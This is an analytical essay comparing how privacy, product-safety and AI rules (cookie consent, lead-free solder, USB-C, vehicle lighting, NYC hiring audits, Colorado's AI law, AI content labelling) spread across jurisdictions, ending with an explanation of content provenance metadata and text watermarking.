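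Yu and colleagues attribute much of the gap to enforcement. By March 2026, EU regulators had issued 833 fines, totaling about €3 billion, for handling personal data without a sufficient legal basis. Brazil's authority had mostly punished failures to respond to data breaches, and India had not yet begun enforcing its law. But the researchers rated only Germany and Spain high on enforcement, and both are subject to the same EU law, so the comparison can't easily separate the effect of enforcement from those of strictness and market size.

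Differences inside the EU are more informative, because every member state applies the same GDPR. Johnson's (2024) review of the economic research reports that several scholars found the law's effects varied with how strict companies thought the national regulator was. This also supports the cost comparison's assumption that companies discount a rule by its chance of being enforced. A government that copies an early or strict statute without funding a regulator will probably achieve less than the original did.

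### How the cookie banner became hard to remove

The cookie banner is the most familiar product of European privacy law, and websites adopted it years before the GDPR. In 2009 EU legislators amended the ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 law on communications privacy, to require websites to get visitors' consent before setting non-essential cookies. Previously, websites only had to tell visitors about these cookies and let them refuse. Member states had until 25 May 2011 to write the change into national law, exactly seven years before the GDPR applied.

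The amendment didn't require a banner. Its preamble suggested that people could consent through their browser settings where this was technically possible and effective. But most browsers accepted cookies by default, and European data protection authorities did not regard an unchanged default as consent. Website owners had to meet the deadline, and they could add a banner without waiting for browser makers. Many early banners stated that anyone who kept browsing had agreed.

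An early study of the Dutch version of the law, cited by Yu and colleagues, concluded that the law had given people no meaningful choice and had filled the web with banners, pop-ups and "cookie walls" that block a page until the visitor accepts cookies.

The GDPR then tightened the definition of consent. Visitors had to agree by a clear action, and website owners had to make withdrawing as easy as agreeing. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the Planet49 case that a pre-ticked box wasn't enough, and that sites had to tell visitors how long cookies last and whether other companies can read them. A site could meet each demand by adding a button, a list of purposes or a longer explanation to its banner. Retrofitting was cheap because the stricter rule added to the existing design without contradicting it.

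Suppliers made the banner harder to replace. Companies such as OneTrust now sell ready-made banners and record visitors' choices, and Yu and colleagues recorded connections to OneTrust on 23.6% of their visits to the common sites. The advertising industry also built a standard way to pass those choices along. A site contacts the advertising companies as usual and sends a record of what the visitor agreed to, and the receiving company is supposed to discard any data it may not use. Replacing the banner with a browser setting would mean changing software at thousands of companies, much as replacing QWERTY meant retraining typists.

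The Commission has tried to move consent into the browser. Its 2017 proposal for a new ePrivacy Regulation would have let people express their choice through software settings, but the member states and Parliament never agreed on a text, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. It tried again in November 2025 with a companion proposal to the Digital Omnibus on AI. This proposal would let people accept or refuse tracking once in their browser and require most websites to respect the signal.

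The cookie proposal had not become law when Yu and colleagues revised their paper in March 2026, and they described the EU as only "moving towards" browser signals. The Commission also proposed a transition of at least two years, so even if legislators had agreed that month, websites would not have had to obey the signals before 2028. Banners would then still have been in use almost two decades after an alternative was suggested.

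Switching costs only partly explain this apparent lock-in. Many website owners benefit from the banner. Researchers have repeatedly found banners that push visitors towards "accept all" or offer no way to refuse. In a sample of 36 sites that Yu and colleagues tested by hand, German visitors who ignored the banner encountered 48.5% fewer trackers than those who accepted. A browser that refused on everyone's behalf would cost those sites advertising revenue. Unlike typists stuck with QWERTY, who might have gained from a joint switch, some companies that maintain banners would lose from one, and they can lobby against it.

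Some US states regulated tracking later than the EU but were first to adopt browser signals. California, Colorado, Connecticut, New Jersey and Oregon treat Global Privacy Control, a signal that a browser sends automatically, as a valid request to opt out. California has enforced this, most recently in a $2.75 million settlement with Disney over opt-outs. These states had no consent banners to replace, and their technical task was easier. An opt-out law lets companies track people until they object, so the browser has to send only a refusal. The EU needs a signal that can also express consent specific enough to satisfy the GDPR.

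## Evidence from product rules

Website owners can show Germans one page and Americans another, but a second version of a physical product may need its own tools, parts and stock. One government's law is therefore more likely to set a worldwide design for physical products than for websites. This kind of law did set worldwide designs for solder and phone connectors, but not for cars, even though carmakers spend heavily on tooling.

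| Product | First binding rule | Strictest rule | Design that resulted | How long it has lasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solder in electronics | EU limit on lead, 1 July 2006 | The same EU limit | Lead-free solder almost everywhere | 20 years so far |
| Phone connectors | EU charger law, 28 December 2024 | The same EU law | USB-C on new iPhones worldwide | Since September 2023 |
| Car exhaust | California, 1966 models | California, for most of the period | Catalytic converters, fitted region by region | Since 1975 in the US, about 1992 in the EU |
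| Headlamps | US state laws after 1940, federal standard from 1968 | US on lamp type, Europe on glare | Sealed lamps in the US, other types in Europe | US sealed-lamp rule ended in 1983; beams still differ |
| Car safety | UN rules from 1960, US federal standards from 1968 | Depends on the test | Separate US and UN versions of many parts | Since the 1960s |

### Lead-free solder

Solder is the metal that joins components to a circuit board. Manufacturers had used solder containing lead for over 40 years when the EU decided to restrict it, according to *Are you ready for lead-free electronics?* The ban became law on 13 February 2003 and applied from 1 July 2006, according to Lau and Liu's *Global Trends in Lead-free Soldering*. From then on, companies could not sell most electronic products in the EU if they contained more than a trace of lead. The law didn't specify a replacement, and the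 industry mostly settled on tin mixed with a little silver and copper.

A year later, Gurnett and Adams (2007), in *RoHS one year later*, told readers in the military and aerospace industries that leaded solder was becoming harder to get. The EU law did not cover military equipment, and manufacturers of that equipment preferred leaded solder because it had decades of test results behind it. They were losing access to it anyway, which makes this the clearest case of de facto spread among the five.

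The reason lies early in the production chain. Leaded solder melts at 183°C and the usual replacement at about 217°C, so factories had to run hotter ovens and component makers had to supply parts that could withstand the heat. Chip suppliers often don't know where the finished product will be sold, and keeping two versions of every part and storing them separately would have cost far more than converting.

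The deadline may have mattered less than this suggests. About a year before it, Electronic Design's *Time Is Ticking... Lead-Free In A Year Or Else* reported that many Japanese manufacturers had been requiring lead-free parts for two to three years. A director at the American chipmaker International Rectifier said Japan had moved first and European industry had followed. But drafts of the EU law had been circulating since 1998, so Japanese companies that exported to Europe may have been preparing for it. International Rectifier was signing 75 to 100 certificates a month for customers who wanted proof that its parts were lead-free. It planned to be ready well before July 2006 so that those customers had time to redesign.

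Engineers had worried about the reliability of lead-free assembly, including the risk of "tin whiskers", hair-thin metal growths that can short a circuit. A trade review published by I-Connect007 after the change found no reports of widespread failures, even though some lead-free products had been in use since 1999, so nobody had much reason to go back to lead. Other governments then passed their own laws. From 2007, California banned some electronic displays that the EU's limits on heavy metals already kept out of Europe, and China made manufacturers disclose the same substances.

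The EU's limit was both the first and the strictest binding rule of its kind, so solder can't show which of the two mattered.

### Apple's change of connector

The EU's charger law, adopted in November 2022, requires a USB-C port on phones, tablets, cameras and similar devices (European Parliament summary, 2022). It has applied to these devices since 28 December 2024 and to laptops since 28 April 2026 (European Commission, *EU common charger rules*, 2024). According to the Government of Ireland, the later date gave laptop makers time to redesign.

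Most phone makers had already moved to USB-C, but Apple had used its own Lightning connector since 2012. In October 2022 its marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, said "We'll have to comply" (MacRumors, *Greg Joswiak*, 2022), but he did not say whether iPhones sold outside the EU would change too (TechSpot). On 12 September 2023 Apple unveiled the iPhone 15 with USB-C for every market, and Fortune (2023) described the port as Apple's new company-wide standard.

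Apple gave a different reason at the launch. One of its vice presidents said USB-C had become "a universally accepted standard", according to DW's *Apple unveils iPhone with USB-C charger in line with EU law* (2023). That was true, and Apple already used USB-C in its laptops and many of its iPads, so it might well have switched the iPhone eventually. But Apple had contested the law, and Joswiak spoke of complying rather than of an existing plan, which suggests the law probably at least brought the change forward.

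Apple's sales calendar explains much of why the change came fifteen months before the deadline, so the timing is weaker evidence than it seems that companies build early for rules they expect. Apple launches phones each September and keeps older models on sale for years. A Lightning phone launched in 2023 would have had to leave European shops the following year, as the iPhone 14 and iPhone SE did. Apple stopped selling those two models in the EU in December 2024 but sold them elsewhere until February 2025. Companies that sell a product for years may therefore have reason to switch to a compliant design well before the legal deadline.

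Tooling alone doesn't explain why Apple changed the connector everywhere. Since 2022 it has sold iPhones without a SIM card tray in the United States and with one in most other countries, so it can vary the case by region. But cables, docks and car chargers have to fit the connector. Selling iPhones with two different connectors would have divided the market for these accessories, and customers who travel would have noticed.

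### Car exhaust

California's first exhaust limits applied to cars of the 1966 model year, and federal limits followed for 1968 models. Carmakers built separate versions, including the "California cars" Vogel describes. Since 1977 federal law has let other states adopt California's limits but not set their own, so carmakers never face more than two sets. The two have slowly converged, and federal regulators designed the limits that began with 2017 models to match California's closely so that companies could sell one car in all fifty states.

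The rules had much less effect on cars sold abroad. To meet US limits, manufacturers began fitting catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust chemically, to most new American cars in 1975. European exporters fitted them to cars bound for the US, but manufacturers left them off most new cars in Western Europe until about 1992, when the European Community's limits in effect required them. Converters added to the cost of every car, and they were ruined by leaded petrol, which most European filling stations sold at the time. In the terms of the worked cost comparison, selling one version everywhere would have saved companies little and cost them a lot per car.

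When China and India introduced modern limits on vehicle emissions around 2000, they based them on the EU's "Euro" standards, which were neither the first nor the strictest. The Euro standards come in numbered stages, so a government could start at stage one while Europe was already at stage three, and move up as its fuel and factories improved. European carmakers were also important investors in China, and the test methods were available through the UN. It is hard to say how much each factor mattered, but an easy first step seems to have mattered more than being early. India reached its equivalent of stage six in April 2020. China's latest limits mix European and American elements.

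### Headlamps and the rule that named a part

American cars adopted the sealed beam in 1940. Its filament, reflector and lens form a single sealed glass unit, which the owner replaces whole when it burns out. Jalopnik's *Why Headlights Went From Warm And Yellow To Retina-Searing White* and many other histories describe this headlamp as a legal requirement from that year.

Sealed-beam headlights came into wide use in 1940, but no federal law required them then. Congress first gave the federal government general power over car safety in 1966. Foster (2020), in *Q&A 2020 No. 1*, a column for car collectors, traces the sealed beam to engineers at General Electric and Chrysler, with help from an association of state highway officials. Nearly every manufacturer adopted it in 1940, but Willys waited a year, Crosley waited until 1948, and three small makers never did. Citroënvie's *The Sealed-beam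 Headlight and North American Citroëns*, an enthusiast's history, also found no 1940 law, though some states later wrote sealed beams into their laws.

The first federal lighting standard, in force from 1968, copied industry practice. It allowed only two 7-inch or four 5¾-inch round sealed lamps, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Lamps, Reflective Devices, and Associated Equipment* (2007), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA. By then European companies were making lamps with separate bulbs and reflectors shaped for each car, and Foster writes that these performed better on real roads. European exporters did not fit American lamps to all their cars. Citroën, for example, sold its DS in Europe with lamps that swivelled with the steering behind glass covers, but the American version had fixed, uncovered lamps.

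NHTSA allowed rectangular sealed lamps in the 1970s and replaceable bulbs in 1983. *FMVSS Interpretation* (Berndt, 1984), an NHTSA lawyer's reply to the German lamp maker Hella, shows manufacturers working out what the new option covered. An industry habit from 1940 became law in 1968 and stayed compulsory until 1983. Of the five cases, this is the best evidence for lock-in, but only within one country.

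The next delay, over adaptive headlamps, was longer. These lamps use a camera to find other vehicles and dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle their drivers. Europe first permitted them in 2006. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Lamps, Reflective Devices, and Associated Equipment* (2022) reports that carmakers were unsure whether the American standard, written around separate high and low beams, allowed them. Toyota asked for a change in 2013, and Volkswagen and BMW later asked for temporary exemptions. NHTSA issued a rule permitting the lamps in February 2022, sixteen years after Europe.

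NHTSA permitted adaptive headlights but wrote its own tests, so permission did not bring European lamps to America. In Europe an engineer judges the lamps during a drive on public roads. US law requires safety standards in objective terms, so NHTSA measures the light on a track. Manufacturers objected that they would need hardware made only for the American market, and NHTSA moved its test closer to the industry's own but kept some differences, such as driving on real curves. Jalopnik reported that only Rivian and Tesla had complied. By September 2026 the lamps were reaching more American drivers, according to TechSpot's *US drivers are finally getting the adaptive headlights Europe has had* (2026). A few days later NHTSA promised to modernise its headlight standards after growing complaints about glare, Bomey (2026) reports in *U.S. moves to modernize headlight standards*.

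### Two ways to approve a car

Headlamp rules are part of a wider split in how countries regulate cars. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the federal standards. Under the UN rules that Europe and many other countries use, regulators must approve samples of a new model before anyone can sell it. A company can't use compliance with one system to satisfy the other.

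The required results differ as well. American crash tests include dummies without seat belts, while UN tests assume that people wear them, so engineers tune airbags differently. On low beams, Mortimer, in *Headlamp Performance Factors Affecting the Visibility of Older Drivers in Night Driving*, found that European rules typically allowed about 400 candela (a measure of brightness) towards oncoming drivers, and that American lamps gave about twice that. The American beam lit the driver's own lane better, but he judged the difference in visibility small in good conditions. Neither rule is stricter overall, because European regulators put more weight on not dazzling others and American regulators on seeing ahead, so the strictest-rule view gives no prediction here.

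People in the industry have long wanted a common system. Maurer (1980), in *History of Automotive Lighting in Europe*, pleaded for harmonisation, which was just beginning, and in 1998 an international committee of lighting experts seemed to have agreed on a common low beam. The rules still differ, probably because complying with different rules costs large companies fairly little. A carmaker can keep the same body and engine, change the lamps, airbag settings and some trim, and spread the cost over hundreds of thousands of cars.

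Emergency braking may soon offer a better test of whether a rule's timing or its strictness matters more. The EU has required automatic braking systems on all new cars since July 2024. The United States issued a more demanding rule that year with a September 2029 deadline, which NHTSA has since moved to extend, as announced in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. If manufacturers sell the stronger American system in Europe, that would support the view that the strictest rule shapes global design. If they upgrade the European system only for American cars, that would suggest they split designs by market.

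### Why some designs went worldwide

Whether a company makes separate versions of a product depends more on where in production the rule applies than on the product's total cost. A ban on lead applies to every supplier of every part, so making two versions of a phone would have required two supply chains. Headlamps and catalytic converters, by contrast, are separate parts that the factory adds to an otherwise shared car. Siegmann and Anderljung's term "early forking" fits the solder case well, although the fork would have occurred in other companies' factories.

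Compatibility between rules mattered too. No government required lead in solder or a Lightning port on a phone, so one design was legal everywhere. But a low beam that met the European rules could fail the American test, and vice versa. Even compatible rules don't guarantee a single product. The UN rules require amber rear turn signals and the American standard accepts amber or red, yet several manufacturers fit amber lamps in Europe and red ones in the United States, presumably because they prefer the look.

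Rules also differ in how they are written. A design rule specifies the technology, as the 1968 headlamp standard did, while a performance rule specifies a result, such as the light reaching a given point, and lets engineers decide how to achieve it. Foster describes the American change as a move towards specifying "what" rather than "how". The lead limit falls between the two because it banned one ingredient but left the choice of substitute open.

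Design rules make products uniform quickly but age badly. In 2009, phone makers including Apple signed a voluntary EU agreement on chargers built around micro-USB, then the common small plug. If the EU had made that plug compulsory, it would have been enforcing an outdated connector within a decade. The EU's 2022 charger law names USB-C, but it lets the Commission update the technical standard without a new law.

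Performance rules go out of date more slowly, but they don't by themselves make countries' requirements match. American law defines a car safety standard as a minimum performance standard, yet questions about how to measure that performance delayed adaptive headlamps for years. Two governments that want the same result can lead manufacturers to make different versions of a product if they test for that result differently.

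None of the five cases shows an early, milder rule setting a worldwide design that then survived a stricter rule. The sealed-beam headlight comes closest, but it survived only where the law protected it. Solder and chargers give slightly more support to the idea that the strictest rule sets the worldwide design, though neither case had a competing rule.

### CE marking and the AI Act

In the 1970s and early 1980s, EU member states tried to agree on detailed design specifications for one product after another, which was slow and left rules out of date. In 1985 they switched to the New Approach, which covers toys, machinery, medical devices and many other goods.

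Under this system the law sets only the safety goals. European standards bodies, in which industry is heavily represented, write technical standards that show how to meet them. A manufacturer may ignore the standards and prove safety some other way, but Siegmann and Anderljung report that most follow them. Once the EU officially lists a standard, it becomes a harmonised standard, and following it gives the manufacturer a legal presumption that its product complies. The manufacturer then checks the product, or for riskier kinds pays an approved outside body to check it, and puts the letters CE on it. The rules apply to everything sold in the EU, including imports, but not to exports.

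The AI Act uses the same steps for high-risk systems, so most providers can assess their own conformity, though some biometric systems need an outside body to assess them. Legislators chose this approach partly because AI was already going into machines and medical devices that needed a CE mark, and a separate regime would have meant two approvals for one product. They also could not have named the right techniques for a technology that was changing so fast, which is why Siegmann and Anderljung think that setting targets suits AI.

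The structure that AI law borrowed from product rules fits AI imperfectly. A toy standard can set a minimum size for parts so that a child can't swallow them. Nobody has a comparable measurement for adequate human oversight of a hiring tool, which may be part of why the AI standards were late. If the law sets only goals, engineers learn what to build from the standard, so the standard's publication can shape a design more than the date the law starts to apply. Companies that need to build before the standard is published will probably use an existing international standard or their own internal practice.

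Siegmann and Anderljung see CE marking as a strong example of the EU's influence abroad. China's 2003 product mark resembles it, New Zealand wrote the European standards into its law, and some European machinery standards became international ones. Shoppers in New Zealand, which has no national safety mark, treat the CE mark as a sign of quality. Their example of Australian winemakers who chose to meet the EU's export requirements is weaker evidence, because it shows de facto spread only if the winemakers also changed the wine they sold at home. The EU also promoted CE marking for decades and signed agreements under which some countries' safety checks count in Europe. The AI Act has had little time to gain that kind of support.

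### What carries over to software

Developers can change software after selling it. Apple had to settle on a connector long before December 2024 because it could not change the port on phones already in shops. A chatbot provider can add a notice on the day a rule takes effect and remove it if the rule is repealed. Software companies therefore have less reason to prepare early, and they are less likely to be stuck with their first design.

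Software companies can also divide a product more finely than carmakers can. Siegmann and Anderljung note that the messaging service WhatsApp changed its privacy terms in 2021 and applied some of the most criticised parts only to users outside Europe, which required no separate manufacturing. Carmakers maintained two exhaust systems for decades, so the makers of CV-sorting software can surely maintain two sets of notices.

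Some parts of AI development resemble the solder case more closely. Thousands of products run on models from a few suppliers, and a supplier may not know which country a customer's product will end up in. If a rule affects how the supplier trains its model, the supplier has the same reason as the chipmakers to keep a single version. But it can meet many other rules by adding a filter after training, an option chipmakers did not have with lead.

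Compatibility may matter as well. A hidden mark in an AI-made image is useful only if other companies' software can read it, which gives platforms and camera makers a reason to agree on one format even where no law requires it. Companies that make hiring tools have no such reason to agree on a format for log files, since hardly anyone outside each company and its auditors needs to read them.

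## Evidence from AI rules on hiring tools and content labels

AI law is newer than privacy law, but two kinds of AI product have had binding rules for long enough to compare. Hiring tools are a useful test because the first rule came from a single city and required little, so if it changed products elsewhere, the most likely reason is that it came early. Labels on AI-made content are useful because four governments imposed similar requirements within a year, after companies had developed their own labeling methods.

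### What New York City requires

New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, binds employers and employment agencies, not the companies that supply the tools. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the requirements. An employer must get a yearly bias audit, publish a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The auditor can't be anyone who helped build or sell the tool or who has a financial stake in the employer or the supplier.

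The audit centres on the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 100 men and 80 women apply, and the tool passes 50 of the men and 30 of the women. The men's rate is 50% and the women's is 37.5%, so the impact ratio for women is 37.5 ÷ 50, or 0.75.

Many tools give each candidate a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Suppose six men score 90, 85, 80, 75, 60 and 50, and four women score 88, 70, 65 and 40. The median is 72.5. Four of the six men score above it but only one of the four women does, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 25 ÷ 66.7, or 0.375. If the woman who scored 70 had scored 76, the median would rise to 75.5, half of each group would score above it, and the ratio would be 1.

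A ratio based on ten people therefore means very little. The city lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but its own example of a tool that scores "culture fit" includes ratios for groups of four people out of 168. That is 2.4%, so an auditor would have to include these groups.

The law sets no minimum ratio. In the culture-fit example, the ratio for Asian women is 0.33, and an employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. The pressure to score well comes from 1978 federal guidelines, which treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue.

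The definition also lets employers avoid an audit through how they use a tool. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to override human conclusions, so two companies can use the same software and only one will need an audit.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched for these audits as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, *Null Compliance*, 2024). Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

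The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of warehouse staff, for example.

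The number of public audits did grow, and another search had gathered 116 by early November 2024. The city still did little to enforce the law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits. When the staff phoned the city's helpline with questions about hiring tools, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place. The department relied on complaints to find violations, and Hoodline (2026) reports that it had received two.

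The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It now has a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to companies dated 17 November, gives more attention to pricing and subscriptions but includes hiring tools among the systems companies should check. The city council has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees (New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026)).

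Local Law 144 is therefore a weaker test of the first-deadline view than its date suggests. It carries fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but employers had little reason to expect one during the law's first two years.

### Colorado's law that never applied

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They failed to agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session that year they only moved the date to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). The law also faced a challenge in federal court and heavy criticism from industry, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

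On 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before Colorado's 2024 AI law was due to start, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) notes that no one will ever have to comply with the 2024 law.

Colorado's new law is much lighter than the old one. It omits the old law's impact assessments and risk-management programmes, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) reports that legislators also dropped the duty of developers and users to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The remaining provisions are mostly notices and rights for individuals. Employers must tell candidates that they use a covered tool, explain its role after a rejection, and let candidates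 correct wrong data about themselves.

Even the new date leaves companies uncertain. The state's lawyers published draft rules in October 2026 that kept the January start, but promised to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the US Chamber of Commerce objected that this promise was not binding and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties (Crenshaw, 2026). Consumer groups including EPIC wanted stronger rules.

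A company that had built an impact-assessment process for February 2026 had prepared for a duty that no longer exists. Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers* advised employers who had been preparing for the June date to redirect their planning to the new duties. Employers who had not prepared had less work to redirect. Colorado's experience supports the cost comparison's assumption that companies should discount a strict rule by the chance that it will take effect. It also shows that lawmakers can change what a rule requires as well as when it takes effect.

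The rewrite also undid a possible case of de jure spread. Colorado's 2024 law regulated "high-risk AI systems", the EU's term. Its replacement regulates "automated decision-making technology", the term California uses in its privacy rules. Colorado made the change before any company had to comply with the 2024 law.

### When the EU's high-risk date moved

The EU kept most of its law but postponed deadlines. The European Parliament reported that it approved the postponement by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. In July 2025 the chief executives of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had asked for a two-year pause. Large technology companies lobbied for simpler rules and more time, while some civil society groups called the result a retreat from hard-won rights, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an article by the public policy scholar Philip Haynes.

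Lobbying is easier to observe than engineering because suppliers rarely announce that they have paused a compliance project. Some did announce work that didn't depend on the EU's date. Workday, a large American supplier of personnel software, said in June 2025 that outside assessors had checked its AI governance against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the US NIST framework, neither of which is a law. A supplier can use the same certificates in every country where it sells, even before the EU's own standards exist.

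Most of those standards have still not been published. The European Parliament notes that the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, later extended to August 2025, and that the standards bodies missed both dates. The bodies published one, on how providers manage quality, in October 2026. The rest were still in development then, fourteen months before the hiring rules are due to apply.

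Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU gave itself more time without fixing the law. She thinks the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Haynes lists more changes than that phrase implies, including lighter paperwork for small companies, a narrower definition of a safety component, and a new article on using sensitive personal data to find and correct bias.

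That last change could matter to the CV-sorting company, because it can't calculate impact ratios for ethnic groups without data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law restricts. But the duties that most affect its design, such as logging and human oversight, remain, so Raposo is largely right about architecture. This also means that a company that had built its logs for August 2026 had only spent the money sooner than necessary, while its counterpart in Colorado had wasted some of its spending.

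### Whether later hiring rules followed New York

None of the main rules that followed New York's requires employers to publish an annual bias audit, as New York does. Illinois has required notice of AI in employment decisions since 1 January 2026 and prohibits its discriminatory use, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). California's civil rights rules, in effect since October 2025, make bias testing relevant evidence in discrimination cases but do not require it. California's separate privacy rules on automated decisions and Colorado's law both apply from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes both as systems of notices, explanations and appeals.

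The rules also differ in which tools they cover. For example, an employer might give a CV score the same weight as three other factors and have a trained recruiter read each application and make the decision.

| Rule | When a hiring tool counts | Is this tool covered? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York City | The employer relies on its output alone, weighs it above every other factor, or lets it overrule people | No |
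| California privacy rules | It makes the decision without real human involvement | No |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | Yes |
| EU, from December 2027 | Its purpose is to filter applications or evaluate candidates | Yes |

A supplier can't know in advance how each customer will weigh the score, so if it sells in Colorado or the EU, it has a reason to build for the rules there, whatever New York requires. This supports the strictest-rule view, but only for the supplier's paperwork and records. Employers can still handle each place separately, and one respondent in Wright and colleagues' study used such hiring tools widely but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

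Lawmakers who responded directly to Local Law 144 treated it as a mistake to correct. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* describes state bills that would cover tools even when a human mainly makes the decision, and would let candidates sue the developers and sellers as well as the employer. The auditing firm Eticas built software that trims its broader bias tests to what the city requires. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) offer the problems they met as lessons for other cities and states. This resembles the learning between governments that Crum expects, although this evidence does not show that Colorado's drafters set a lower threshold because New York's had failed.

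The law may have had more effect on suppliers. A month after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had found 19 published audits, five of them from software vendors that the law doesn't bind. Customers presumably asked for them, and a vendor can show the same audit to an employer in Chicago. But a vendor can publish an audit without redesigning its product.

Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that the Cornell students collected, only nine were below 0.8. Employers with bad results may have kept them private, which the law's loose definition makes easy. Suppliers may also have already tuned their tools to the federal 0.8 guideline. If so, the earliest rule to influence the design of hiring tools was written in 1978 for paper tests and interviews, and New York City only required companies to report a figure they already tracked.

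### Four laws on labelling

Content labels work differently because a label on an image can travel with the file into places where no law requires labels. A label can be a visible notice that AI made the content or a machine-readable mark that lets software detect this.

| | China | South Korea | California | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start date set in law | 1 September 2025 | 22 January 2026, with fines after at least a year | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marks from systems already on the market |
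| Main targets | AI services, online platforms, app stores | AI services | AI systems with over a million monthly users | Makers of AI systems; users who publish deepfakes |
| Visible label | Required where content could mislead people | Required for realistic fakes | The service must offer it as an option | Required for deepfakes |
| Machine-readable mark | Required in the file's metadata | Allowed instead of a visible label on other content | Required in images, video and audio | Required, including for text |
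| Method | Set by a national standard | Mostly open | Must fit industry standards | Open, with a voluntary code |

China's labelling measures are the most specific. A national standard issued with them requires letters on an image to be at least 5% as tall as the image's shorter side, so a picture 1,000 pixels wide and 1,500 high needs letters at least 50 pixels tall. A service can mark audio with a spoken notice or a rhythm of beeps that spells "AI" in Morse code. The hidden label, stored in the file's metadata, records that AI made the content, who provided the service and a reference number.

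Chinese platforms must check uploads for signs that AI made them. If a file's metadata identifies it as AI-made, the platform labels it as AI-made. If the metadata is missing but the user says AI made the file, the platform labels it as possibly AI-made. If the platform finds only other traces of AI generation, it labels the file as suspected AI-made. A user can ask an AI service for a copy without a visible label, but the service has to explain the user's responsibilities and keep a record for at least six months.

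South Korea's looser law lets a service mark ordinary AI content invisibly if it also tells the user once that AI produced it. Only realistic fake audio, images or video need a clearly noticeable label, and artists can place it where it doesn't spoil the work.

California's AI Transparency Act became law in September 2024 and was due to take effect in January 2026, but legislators postponed it to the same day as the EU's rule. The act requires a hidden mark that identifies the provider, the system and its version, and the time of creation, and includes a unique number. The mark must be as hard to remove as technically feasible. Each provider must also offer the public a free tool that detects its marks.

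Article 50 of the AI Act requires marks on AI-generated content to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible, but it doesn't specify a technique. The Commission had experts draft a voluntary code of practice to explain how to meet this requirement. In the first draft, from December 2025, they concluded that no single technique was good enough and called for several layers, mainly digitally signed metadata plus an invisible watermark in the content itself. They also proposed a common icon for deepfakes.

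### How the hidden marks work

The most widely used form of signed metadata is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. When a tool makes an image, it writes a record of what it did, calculates a short digital fingerprint of the image, and signs both with the tool maker's key. Software that later opens the file recalculates the fingerprint. If the two fingerprints don't match, the image has changed since it was signed. But a screenshot doesn't include the record, and many websites strip metadata from uploads.

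An invisible watermark survives more of this because it is part of the content. Google DeepMind's SynthID makes tiny changes to an image's pixels that people can't see but a trained detector can find, often even after cropping or compression. The mark is robust but not very interoperable, because other companies' software can't read it without access to the detector. This is the practical reason the draft code uses layers.

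Text is harder to watermark than images because it has no spare pixels in which to hide a signal. In January 2023, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a method that works as the model writes. Before the model picks each word, the method uses the previous word to split the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" halves, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green word. Readers don't notice the difference, but a detector that has the sorting rule can find the watermark by counting green words.

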